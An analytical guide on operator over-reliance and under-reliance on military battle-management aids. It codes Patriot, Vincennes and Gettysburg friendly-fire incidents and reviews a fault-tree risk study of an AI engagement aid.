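# Operator Trust in AI Engagement Recommendations: How to Analyse Over-Trust and Under-Trust in Battle Management

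## Battle-management aids and what it means to trust them

A battle-management aid is software that combines data from radars and other sensors and recommends how a military force should respond to a threat. Its main output is the engagement recommendation, which is advice on whether to fire, at which track, with which weapon and when. A track is the sensors' running record of one moving object, such as an aircraft, drone or missile. The operator, who may be one person or a whole crew, accepts, changes or rejects the advice. US military texts usually call the operator the "warfighter".

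Such aids need not contain any artificial intelligence. Patriot, the US Army's ground-based air-defence system, and Aegis, its counterpart on US Navy ships, have for decades sorted tracks by rules that people set in advance, and both can fire without a human command. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021), a Naval Postgraduate School study, still described air and missile defence as running without AI. The best-known accidents therefore come from rule-based systems, and applying their lessons to machine learning means extrapolating. That seems reasonable for lessons about the operator, who faces much the same choice whatever kind of software produces the advice, but it is less reliable for lessons about the software itself.

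Operators using an aid can fail by following wrong advice, rejecting right advice, or deciding too late for the choice to matter. A remedy for one failure can easily make another more likely. For example, an extra confirmation step protects against wrong advice but uses up seconds the operator may need to act on right advice.

### One track through an engagement

Suppose a radar at a defended base detects an object that matches no flight plan. Cruz and colleagues divide what follows into four functions: sense, communicate, engage and kill assessment.

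A sensor detects an object, repeated detections build a track, and the system or a person then gives the track an identity, such as friendly, unknown or hostile. Nobody sees the object itself, so the identity has to be inferred from data. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) explains that on Patriot and Aegis these data are the track's location and speed, its electronic emissions, and its response to Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a coded radio query that friendly aircraft should answer. An AI aid would process these data and propose an identity while the operator supervises.

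In the communicate function, the operator and the aid decide on a course of action, and the output is an engagement command. Either the software then carries out the engagement on its own, or the operator stays in the loop and works from the pre-planned responses in the CONOPS (concept of operations), the written plan for how the force will fight. Engagements are slower when the operator stays in the loop.

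Engaging means selecting a launcher, sending it the launch command and launching the interceptor. Kill assessment then establishes whether the threat is still flying, and if it is, the sequence returns to firing. In the Naval Postgraduate School model, this loop repeats until an interceptor hits. A real battery may run out of interceptors or time first, and the operator has less time left at each new recommendation to fire.

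The aid can advise on a track's identity, the course of action, the launcher, and whether to shoot again. A person can make the decision at each point, but some decisions are harder than others. Cruz and colleagues describe a 1993 study of Aegis cruisers by Kaempf, Wolf and Miller, which found that operators struggled most with assessing the situation and getting the information they needed to do so, and had less difficulty engaging the threat. If that still holds, the aid's most consequential advice is probably the identity it proposes, because much of what follows is procedure once a crew judges a track hostile. An analysis that covers only the decision to fire would miss that earlier judgement.

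### Advice, consent and veto

Designers can divide the work between aid and operator in three basic ways. In the first, the aid only displays a recommendation, and the operator carries out any engagement. In the second, the aid prepares the engagement and executes it if the operator consents. In the third, the aid fires on any track that meets set conditions unless the operator vetoes the shot.

The practical difference between these modes is what happens when the operator does nothing. Under advice or consent, a distracted or undecided operator lets the track through, which is a missed engagement if the track was hostile. Under veto, the missile launches unless the operator stops it, so the same inaction causes a false engagement if the track was an airliner.

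Patriot and Aegis offer versions of these arrangements as selectable modes. In Patriot's semiautomatic mode, the system identifies and ranks threatening targets, but a user must engage them. Aegis has a close equivalent called Auto SM (for Standard Missile). Both modes sit somewhere between advice and consent, because the machine selects the targets and a person fires. Patriot's automatic engagement mode and Aegis's Auto-Special mode are veto arrangements, in which the system fires on threats that meet the set parameters and a human can halt it.

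An Aegis crew can automate identification separately from firing. It can activate, singly or together, one set of rules that sends IFF queries, another that assigns identities, and a third that removes tracks from the display when they look like weather or other clutter. A crew can therefore keep the decision to fire while automating the identifications it depends on. The phrase "human in the loop" applies both to that crew and to one that identifies every track by hand.

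A system's selected mode may also differ from how its crew uses it. Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In two, the system misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In the other, friendly forces mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system. According to the 2024 brief by Kahn and colleagues, in some of these incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a human confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track. One researcher cited in the brief holds that a semi-automatic system with badly trained staff is in effect fully automatic.

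There is still a serious case for the veto arrangement. Johnson, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions*, argue that the right degree of automation depends on how much decision risk a force can accept, and that it should change with the situation. People can weigh the options when there is time, but a more automated mode may be the only effective defence when time is very short. The argument is strongest when few harmless objects resemble the threat. It is weaker when an aircraft does not answer an IFF query, because a friendly aircraft with faulty equipment would not answer either.

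### Trust, reliance and the four outcomes

Trust is an attitude, the degree to which the operator expects the aid to be right, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on its recommendation. The two often go together, but a sceptical operator may follow the advice because there is no time to check it, and a trusting one may reject it because the rules of engagement forbid the shot. Agreement with the aid does not prove reliance either, because an operator who had already judged the track hostile would have fired without it. Detecting reliance requires knowing what the operator would have done alone, so some experiments record the operator's first answer before showing the advice.

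The vocabulary comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. In a 1997 paper, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished misuse of automation, or relying on it too much, from disuse, or neglecting it. In 2004, John Lee and Katrina See described trust as an attitude that guides reliance without fully determining it. They said designers should aim to match trust to the automation's real capability, and they called this match calibration.

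Calibrated trust matches an aid's reliability in the situation at hand, rather than its average reliability. Suppose an aid correctly identifies 98 of every 100 ballistic missiles but only 80 of every 100 aircraft. An operator who expects it to be right 90% of the time, close to the midpoint of the two rates, trusts it too little with missiles and too much with aircraft.

Advice can be right or wrong, and the operator can follow it or reject it, which gives four outcomes. Following right advice and rejecting wrong advice are the two good ones. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. The harm depends on what the advice was:

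| The aid recommends | The track is | Operator follows the advice | Operator rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | Hostile | Threat engaged | Missed engagement, through under-reliance |
| Fire | Not hostile | False engagement, through over-reliance | Error caught |
| Hold fire | Not hostile | Track passes unharmed | False engagement, through under-reliance |
| Hold fire | Hostile | Missed engagement, through over-reliance | Error caught |

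The table shows that over-trust and under-trust can each lead to the deaths of friendly forces or civilians, and that each can let enemies through. It leaves out delay. An operator who accepts correct advice to fire, but does so too late, has followed the advice and still missed the engagement.

The Patriot operators who confirmed a misidentified track belong in the second row. The USS Vincennes, the Aegis cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 with nearly 300 people aboard, usually goes in the third. Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but two studies co-written by Lauren Kahn differ on what the crew did with that information. According to the 2024 brief, the crew did not seem to recognise it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that they rejected it, and only rejection is under-reliance in the strict sense. If the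 crew never took in the correct output, the problem was the display or their workload, and more trust in the aid might not have helped.

Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on automated systems, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject algorithmic advice in favour of one's own judgment. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin point out that a person without automation bias is not necessarily averse to algorithms, but they hold that strong automation bias rules out aversion. That is true of any single judgment, but as the example of the imaginary aid shows, one operator could over-rely on aircraft identifications and under-rely on missile warnings in the same watch.

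Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong guidance, such as firing on a false alert. An error of omission is failing to act because no alert came. If the Aegis rules for clutter removed a real missile from the display, and the crew took its absence as proof that no missile was there, that would be an omission. Such a case fits in the table's last row if the missing alert is treated as a recommendation to hold fire. But it is harder to catch than bad advice, because nothing prompts the operator to check and a log of accepted and rejected recommendations will contain no entry for it. Omissions may also attract less scrutiny afterwards. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite psychological research in which people assigned less blame to harmful inaction than to equally harmful action.

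### Aids in use in 2026

The most prominent American aid is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, an early Pentagon AI effort. It uses computer vision, machine learning and data integration to help staff identify targets. According to the 2026 study by Kahn and colleagues, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps had used Maven before that year to match, with twenty people, the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than two thousand support staff during the 2003 Iraq war. The study also cites Manson's 2026 reporting that US Central Command used Maven extensively in the 2026 war with Iran, and that senior commanders received in minutes information that had once taken hours or days. It credits such aids with a key part in the US ability to attack thousands of targets in a short period. None of this measures how often Maven's proposals were wrong or how often staff rejected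 them.

Maven and Patriot differ in how much time people have to check a recommendation. An aid like Maven proposes targets to a staff that may have hours to compare sources, ask for another image or consult a lawyer, so a force can ask whether people made those checks. An air-defence aid advises on an object that is already on its way. Army guidance from 2002 warned Patriot users that the time for an engagement decision against ballistic missiles is very limited. Because the operator can do little checking during an engagement, most of it has to happen beforehand, in design, testing and training.

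The boundary can move with workload, though. A staff with a whole day to review a thousand proposals has about a minute and a half for each, if one team reviews them in turn. Review time was part of the dispute over Lavender, an Israeli system that helped generate targeting recommendations in Gaza. According to initial reports, operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think those reports were probably incorrect and emphasise the confidence levels that human commanders accepted. The useful figure for an analyst is the time a person actually spends on each recommendation, which the type of aid does not determine.

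### The US rule on human judgment

The current US rule is in Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, made the last publicly confirmed revision in January 2023. The directive requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department's announcement of the revision also listed a requirement that systems demonstrate their performance and reliability under realistic conditions. The think tank CNAS (2023) noted that the revision left the human-judgment wording unchanged, and the Arms Control Association noted that the department had again left "appropriate levels" undefined.

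The wording does not require a human decision before each shot, so on its face it is compatible with advice, consent and veto. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so one could argue that it does not cover software that only proposes targets and has no link to a launcher.

President Trump's memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the 2023 directive and called for a review every year after that. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) dates the memorandum to 5 June 2026, which put the deadline in early September. It is unconfirmed whether the department has issued the update, so anyone who relies on the 2023 wording should first check that it is still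 in force.

The Pentagon approved a revision of its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV in June, describes the document, which Bloomberg journalists reviewed. The doctrine says that humans initiate actions in current practice, and it anticipates systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring", which resembles the veto arrangement. It also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

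To calibrate their trust in these systems, operators need someone to keep measuring how reliable the systems are. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools for target identification and tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the 10 officials did not know whether their project would have continuous monitoring after deployment. The sample is small, and some projects were at an early stage. But an aid's reliability can change when the enemy changes tactics or engineers update the software, and without monitoring, an operator has only old test results and personal experience to judge it by.

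## Classifying past incidents by what the system said and what the crew did

Accident investigations are the best public evidence of how crews use battle-management aids, because investigators can interview the crew and read the recorded data. Investigators look for causes, and sometimes for people to blame, so they rarely sort their findings into over-reliance and under-reliance. Later writers do, and they can disagree about the same event. A safer method is to code each incident in a fixed order, starting with the facts and ending with the trust failure.

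The order matters because a label changes how an analyst reads the rest of the incident. Someone who starts by calling the 2003 Patriot shootdowns automation bias will look for, and find, plenty of evidence that the crews were too trusting. A broken transponder (the device on an aircraft that answers IFF queries) or a badly chosen software setting will then seem secondary, although fixing either might have saved an aircraft.

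### A coding sheet for one incident

The sheet has five entries:

1. What the system displayed or advised. Sensor data such as altitude differ from an identity that the software assigns to a track, and both differ from advice to fire, so the entry should state which of them appeared. It should also give the engagement mode and any signal that the crew expected but did not get.
2. What the crew believed. This covers the equipment as well as the object, because a crew can be right about a track and wrong about what the launcher will do next. Members of one crew may believe different things, so the entry should name the person.
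3. What they did. Inaction belongs here whenever the system fires unless somebody stops it.
4. What was true, again of both the object and the equipment.
5. How many seconds they had, counted from the moment the output appeared to the last moment at which a different choice would have changed the result. If the analyst has no reliable figure, the entry should stay blank, because a guess here can decide the whole classification.

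Each entry needs a source. Where sources conflict, the analyst should keep both versions and note whether each comes from investigators, a witness or a later commentator. An engagement may involve several decisions, such as whether to launch and whether to let the missile fly on, and each needs its own set of entries.

The analyst asks which trust failure occurred, if any, only after doing this. Both over-reliance and under-reliance require that the aid gave advice or identified a contact, and that the person deciding took this in. If the software only displayed data and the crew misread them, neither term applies, because there was no recommendation to follow or reject. The same is true if the advice never reached the person deciding.

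Acceptance alone does not establish trust, so it also helps to ask whether the crew would have fired without the aid and whether they had time for any check that could have changed their minds.

The sheet is meant only to establish whether trust in the aid was part of an accident. An analyst who wants to explain the whole accident can use a fuller model, such as Nancy Leveson's Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Process (STAMP), which McCarthy's MIT thesis applied to one of the Patriot shootdowns.

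### The RAF Tornado

On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The main public source is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the official summary of the RAF board of inquiry. It provides unusually good information for all five entries.

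The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared indicating an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming directly towards them. The battery sent an IFF query and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide. They believed they were under attack and launched in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. The object was a friendly aircraft whose IFF did not work.

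The word "misidentification" covers three separate failures here. The software classified the track wrongly, the identification signal was missing, and the crew accepted the result.

The wrong classification came from settings that people had chosen. Patriot recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they were based on the many types available worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent towards the airfield. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

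This setting mattered because Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft. Its role was to engage only ballistic missiles and, in self-defence, anti-radiation missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel that reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. If the software had classified the Tornado as an aircraft, the crew would have had no reason to consider firing.

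Problems with both the aircraft and the battery contributed to the missing signal. The Tornado should have responded on Mode 4, an encrypted form of IFF, and the battery's Mode 4 equipment was working. Ground crew had checked the aircraft's system before engine start and found it in order, but the board found no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board considered this a contributory factor, although a power failure that shut down the whole transponder would have prevented a Mode 1 response as well.

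Patriot's classification already took the lack of an IFF reply into account. When the crew saw a missile symbol and also saw that the track had not answered, the missing reply seemed to be a second reason to fire, but it was already part of the first. Checking an aid's conclusion against one of its own inputs is not an independent check, though anyone coding the crew's behaviour could mistake it for one.

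On why the crew accepted the classification, the board found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and did not focus on recognising false alarms. The crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider air picture. The board thought a better picture would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft without a working IFF. It also concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, Patriot would probably have reclassified the track when the Tornado's flight path changed.

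The case therefore meets the definition of over-reliance, because the aid's identification was wrong and the crew acted on it. This classification describes the outcome and does not settle whether the crew judged badly. Waiting would have saved the Tornado, but it might have killed the crew if the track had been a real anti-radiation missile. The crew had one minute, no outside picture and no transponder reply, and it is hard to point to anything on their display that should have made them doubt the identification.

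American and British investigators agreed that the crew had followed their rules but emphasised different causes. A Defense.gov story, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), reports US Central Command's view that Patriot misidentified the aircraft because its transponder failed. The British board listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the rules of engagement and the routing of aircraft. Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The British account is more useful for coding, because an analyst who considered only the transponder would recommend better transponders and leave in place the software setting that classified an aircraft with no transponder signal as a missile.

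### The Navy F/A-18

Less than two weeks later, on 2 April, Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that was flying back to the carrier Kitty Hawk and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The most detailed public account of this second shootdown suggests a different kind of error from over-trust, although many accounts group it with the first as an example of crews trusting a machine too much.

That account comes from *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Army's human-factors study of the shootdowns. He writes that after the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before the system could fire, so batteries put their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but it could not engage anything until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

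Then the system reported a ballistic missile. The track was false, and analysts later attributed it to electromagnetic interference between radars. The tactical director, the officer controlling the batteries from the battalion command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant to prepare for an engagement, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. Hawley thinks the director either did not know about the automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. The interceptor's own seeker searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and detected the F/A-18 instead.

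On this account, the director had not yet accepted the system's conclusion when the missile launched, and he believed he still had a decision to make. He misunderstood what the system would do in its current mode, which human-factors researchers call a mode error. Lower trust in Patriot's identifications would not necessarily have prevented it, since a sceptical officer might also want his launchers ready while he thought. A display warning him that readying the launchers would now make the system fire might well have prevented it.

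The crew faced a further decision after launch, because an operator could still have aborted the missile in flight. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it found that he had enough evidence to terminate the engagement. Hawley regards that finding as an obvious case of hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was easier to foresee than it was. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004), a newspaper report on the investigation, quotes a Central Command spokeswoman as saying that no disciplinary action was warranted. If the director did not abort the missile because he believed the false track, that part of the event would be over-reliance, but the public record does not establish what he believed.

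The sources also disagree on whether the track was false. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, wrote that the system misclassified the F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile, and the Defense Science Board described the event the same way. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* also reports that investigators found two batteries had misidentified the jet as an incoming missile.

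The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If the software misread a real aircraft, tighter classification criteria or a working IFF exchange might have corrected the error. If interference created a track where nothing was flying, an IFF query aimed at that point would get no answer, however well the aircraft's transponder worked. Hawley's later version gives a more detailed mechanism and explains how the interceptor ended up on an aircraft. But he published it fourteen years after the event, and the Defense Science Board had warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of these incidents. The entry for what was true should therefore read "no ballistic missile, origin of the track disputed".

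The sources also disagree about the crews' conduct. According to NBC News, investigators found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, although the published summary gave no details. Hawley says that in both shootdowns the crews did what they had been trained to do. Both claims could be true if practice in the batteries had drifted from the written procedure, but nothing in the summary shows that it had. An analyst should record both claims and not base a conclusion on either.

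According to Hawley's 2007 report, operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify tracks, but that information never reached operator training, and users went on believing that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. Hawley cautions against blaming the operators too much, because the decisions behind that belief went back years and involved developers, trainers and commanders. The entry on belief should therefore record who gave the crew the belief, where the evidence allows.

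The Defense Science Board's review covers both losses and identifies failures beyond the crews' trust in the aid. It found that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and that air-defence systems did not share a common picture, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Its other criticism, the only one mainly about reliance on the aid, was of a largely automatic way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor fit for a sky full of friendly aircraft.

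### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 after mistaking the airliner for an Iranian fighter. Writers on military AI often contrast the case with Patriot, as an example of people who should have trusted the machine and did not. Kahn and colleagues, for example, cite it in their 2026 article as evidence that algorithm aversion can do as much harm as automation bias.

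The article cites only the 2024 brief by Kahn and colleagues for its claim that the crew rejected a correct identification, so the two works count as one piece of evidence. The brief makes a weaker claim, that the crew did not seem to recognise the information and reported a descending military aircraft when the airliner was climbing.

It remains unclear from the brief whether Aegis gave an identification at all. The brief's examples of identities that a person or the automatic rules can assign to a track are "friend", "unknown" and "hostile", but not "civilian airliner". When the brief states that Aegis identified a civilian aircraft ascending from launch, it may mean that the software assigned the track an identity of this kind. It may also mean that the consoles displayed a rising altitude and a civilian IFF code, from which a person could have worked out that the track was a climbing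 civilian aircraft.

The analyst should settle this from the Navy's 1988 inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. Published summaries of it usually describe crew members misreading or misreporting accurate sensor data under stress, not overruling a verdict from the software. That favours the second reading, under which the case is not under-reliance. The coding should stay provisional until the analyst has checked the inquiry for the identification rules that were active, the identity attached to the track at each moment, and who or what had assigned it.

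The right fix depends on what the software showed the crew. If it had marked the track as civilian and the captain knew it, the crew needed either more trust in the software or a rule requiring them to explain why they were overriding it. If the crew had only columns of numbers, the Navy needed a display that made it obvious when an aircraft was climbing.

The sheet should also record the crew's expectations, which had little to do with the aid. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian vessels at the time. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. A crew in that position might have read ambiguous data as a threat on any system, automated or not.

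### USS Gettysburg

The most recent case happened in the Red Sea on the night of 21 to 22 December 2024. The Aegis cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. The first destroyed its target after both crew members had ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. The Navy released its 152-page investigation a year later with many of the conclusions redacted. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* are press accounts of its contents.

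The entry on system output is incomplete. Air Force Times reports that the two jets were tagged "unknown" when they should have been tagged "friendly". It also mentions a track that people had falsely identified as an anti-ship cruise missile, and TWZ reports that the ship had identified the first jet as such a missile. The tags may have changed as the jets approached. Neither account establishes whether the Aegis software or a sailor assigned them, or whether the software recommended an engagement.

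The missing signals are much clearer. The ship's IFF had been failing intermittently in several ways, including stale displays and replies that did not match tracks from other sensors. Link 16, the data link ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m., and had performed poorly for weeks. The Gettysburg had also reduced its main radar's coverage while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the engagement. A radar plane overhead also had radar trouble.

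The crew knew little of this. They believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, and the watchstanders, the sailors on duty at the consoles, had what investigators called an "expectation and false belief" that both IFF and Link 16 were working. An aircraft's failure to identify itself is evidence that it is hostile only if the equipment that receives friendly signals is working. Given those beliefs, an unidentified aircraft approaching the carrier looked hostile, particularly on a night when the Houthis, the Yemeni armed group, were firing missiles and drones at the strike group.

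The crew therefore trusted a machine too much, but the clearest evidence concerns their trust in IFF. Whether they also over-relied on an engagement recommendation from Aegis depends on the entry that the press accounts do not settle. The error resembles the omissions that automation bias produces. Unlike the fault in the Tornado case, which was on the aircraft, where the battery's crew could not have found it, the faults that investigators documented here were on the cruiser itself, and its crew had been dealing with them for weeks. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem later turned out to affect other surface ships.

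Stopping the engagement went badly too. After a radio call of "Stop shooting at us", the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The two launches were within about a minute of each other, so even a prompt order might have come too late for the second jet. The delay belongs on the sheet as a separate failure, one of command and communication, and it would have mattered more if the ship had kept firing. The crew targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it, and neither press account explains why.

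The investigators judged that the captain's decision to shoot was wrong when measured against all the information available to him. They also found that he had low situational awareness (a poor grasp of what was happening around him) and that his team could not help him regain it. These findings rest on different standards, because information can be available on a ship without reaching the person who decides. Analysts coding his belief should use only the information that reached him. Neither press account gives the number of seconds he had, so it is impossible to tell from them whether he could have obtained the missing information before a real cruise missile would have hit.

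### What the cases support

The table sets out the coding with the uncertain entries left open.

| Case | System output | Crew's belief | Crew's action | Truth | Time | Trust failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAF Tornado, 2003 | Symbol for an anti-radiation missile; no IFF reply | A missile was attacking the battery | Launched in self-defence | Friendly aircraft with faulty IFF | About one minute | Over-reliance, with little chance to check |
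| Navy F/A-18, 2003 | Ballistic-missile track, with batteries in automatic mode | Readying the launchers would not fire them | Ordered launchers to ready; did not abort the missile | No ballistic missile; origin of track disputed | Not established | Mode error at launch; possible over-reliance afterwards |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Accurate data; identity from the software unconfirmed | A military aircraft was descending | Fired | Airliner, climbing | To be taken from the Navy inquiry | Probably misread data; under-reliance only if the crew rejected a correct identity |
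| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Jets tagged "unknown" or as a cruise missile; source of tags unconfirmed | All friendly aircraft had landed and IFF worked | Fired at two jets | Friendly jets; ship's IFF faulty | Not established | Over-trust in IFF; reliance on Aegis advice unconfirmed |

Only the Tornado incident fits a trust category without a large qualification. The evidence for treating Patriot as a case of too much trust and the Vincennes as a case of too little is weaker than commonly assumed. If the Vincennes crew misread data, none of the four incidents is a confirmed case of under-reliance. That would not show that under-reliance is rare, because all four are false engagements, and investigators seldom have wreckage to examine when a crew rejects good advice and nothing happens.

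Hindsight affects every row because anyone coding these events knows that the aircraft was friendly, and clues pointing that way stand out more in a transcript than they did on a crowded display. The Army board's view of the F/A-18 shows that professional investigators are open to the same criticism. A partial safeguard is to have one person prepare the record up to the moment of launch and another code the belief and the available checks without being told how the event ended. This works better with obscure incidents and exercise logs than with the Vincennes, which most people in the field would recognise.

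Four cases over 36 years are also too few to estimate a rate. All of them involve American forces and two families of rule-based systems, and the Patriot losses are not independent. They happened in the same war under the same training, and the standby procedure that led to the tactical director's mistake was adopted because of the Tornado loss. New cases will appear, but early news reports seldom contain enough detail to code them. TWZ's *Tragic friendly fire incidents are nothing new in modern air warfare*, written on the day of a 2026 loss over Kuwait, reported that the six crew members were safe and that details were still to come. Coding that loss would require official findings on what the operators saw and did.

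The biggest gap is that ordinary successes are missing. According to Hawley's 2007 report, US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the 2003 war, and two hit friendly aircraft. The other nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the Defense Science Board counted eight as successes and one as a probable success. Crews with the same training and much the same trust in the system produced both results, so an analyst who studied only the two losses would conclude that trusting Patriot was always a mistake.

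The 18% also leaves out every track on which Patriot made an error and someone held fire, so it doesn't measure how often the aid was wrong or how often crews accepted wrong advice. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls in the 1991 Gulf War, but such reports rarely include what the display showed or why the operator hesitated.

Excessive caution can go unrecorded in the same way. After the F/A-18 loss, the Air Force barred Patriot units from engaging anything without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for that to be practical, so the order in effect took Patriot out of action. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the restriction led to no incident that could be investigated.

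## Building the failure tree for one engagement

Accident records cover only failures that have already happened, mostly on systems older than the aid a force is about to buy. For a new aid, the analyst has to work out in advance how an engagement could go wrong. Safety engineers often do this with a fault tree, a diagram that starts with a bad outcome and traces backwards through everything that could cause it.

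The top of the tree is the mishap, such as an enemy missile hitting a city. The next level lists the hazards, which are the conditions that would let the mishap happen, and the level below that lists the failure modes that could create each hazard. For example, a late response is a hazard, and a crew that cannot agree on what to do is one failure mode that could cause it.

The tree also has to show how causes combine. An OR gate means any one cause is enough to produce the event above it, and an AND gate means all of them have to occur together. Choosing the wrong gate can badly distort the result, because adding a cause under an OR gate makes the event more likely, while adding one under an AND gate usually makes it less likely.

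Cruz and colleagues built trees for three air and missile defence scenarios, one of which is about operators' trust in an aid. The work was a master's project by five students, two of whom worked for the Missile Defense Agency. It is a good example because it gives enough detail to check its reasoning, and some of its mistakes would be easy to repeat.

### The scenario and its four hazards

An intercontinental ballistic missile that may carry a nuclear warhead is heading for the continental United States. Sensors detect and track it, and a command network passes the data to the responsible leaders, who choose a response using established procedures. An AI aid uses the same data to recommend a response. The operators follow either that recommendation or their own concept of operations (CONOPS). The analysis covers what can go wrong when the recommendation and the CONOPS differ.

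The mishap is that the warhead gets through. Cruz and colleagues identify four hazards that could lead to it. The defenders may respond too late or choose an ineffective countermeasure. They may also select the wrong object, since a long-range missile can release decoys and debris along with its warhead. The interceptor may arrive at the wrong place or time.

Under each hazard, the study separates user failures from AI failures. It lists 15 entries, 7 for the user and 8 for the AI, but only 13 distinct failure modes, because two of the AI failures each appear under two hazards.

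| Hazard | Side | Failure mode | Likelihood | Impact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late response | User | Failure to make a time-sensitive decision | High | Critical | High |
| Late response | User | Failure of timely protocols with the aid | Medium low | Moderate | Low |
| Late response | AI | Failure to provide a timely recommendation | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Late response | AI | Failure to update a time-sensitive recommendation | Low | Serious | Low |
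| Ineffective countermeasure | User | Conflicting recommendations | Medium high | Critical | High |
| Ineffective countermeasure | AI | Wrong countermeasure calculation | Medium low | Serious | Moderate |
| Ineffective countermeasure | AI | Wrong misfire protocol or calculation | Medium high | Critical | High in the text, Moderate in the summary |
| Wrong object selected | User | Outdated CONOPS | Low | Moderate | Low |
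| Wrong object selected | User | Limited training | Medium high | Moderate | Moderate |
| Wrong object selected | AI | Wrong impact calculation | Medium low | Critical | Moderate |
| Wrong object selected | AI | Failure to detect a subsystem error | Medium | Serious | Moderate |
| Wrong place or time of intercept | User | Delayed decision after conflicting recommendations | Medium high | Serious | High |
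| Wrong place or time of intercept | User | Incorrect CONOPS or training | Medium high | Moderate | Moderate |
| Wrong place or time of intercept | AI | Wrong impact calculation | Medium | Critical | High |
| Wrong place or time of intercept | AI | Failure to update a time-sensitive recommendation | Medium | Critical | High |

The "user" category covers more than operator errors. Only three of its seven entries describe something operators do during the engagement: failing to decide, deciding late, and not keeping to the timing the aid requires. Commanders and trainers are responsible for outdated CONOPS and poor training. A conflict between recommendations becomes a failure only when somebody makes the wrong choice or takes too long to choose. An analyst who adds up all the user entries to estimate how much of the risk comes from operators would therefore attribute other people's failures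 to them.

### How likelihood and impact produce a rating

The team gave each failure mode one of five likelihood levels, from low to high, and one of five impact levels, from negligible to critical. They then used a grid of the two scales to rate each mode's risk as Low, Moderate or High.

Numbering the likelihood and impact scales from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two scores reproduces all 15 ratings. Products up to 6 are Low, those from 8 to 12 are Moderate, and those of 15 or more are High. A delayed decision scores 4 for both likelihood and impact, so its product is 16 and its rating is High. Limited training has the same likelihood but scores 3 for impact, which gives 12, a Moderate rating.

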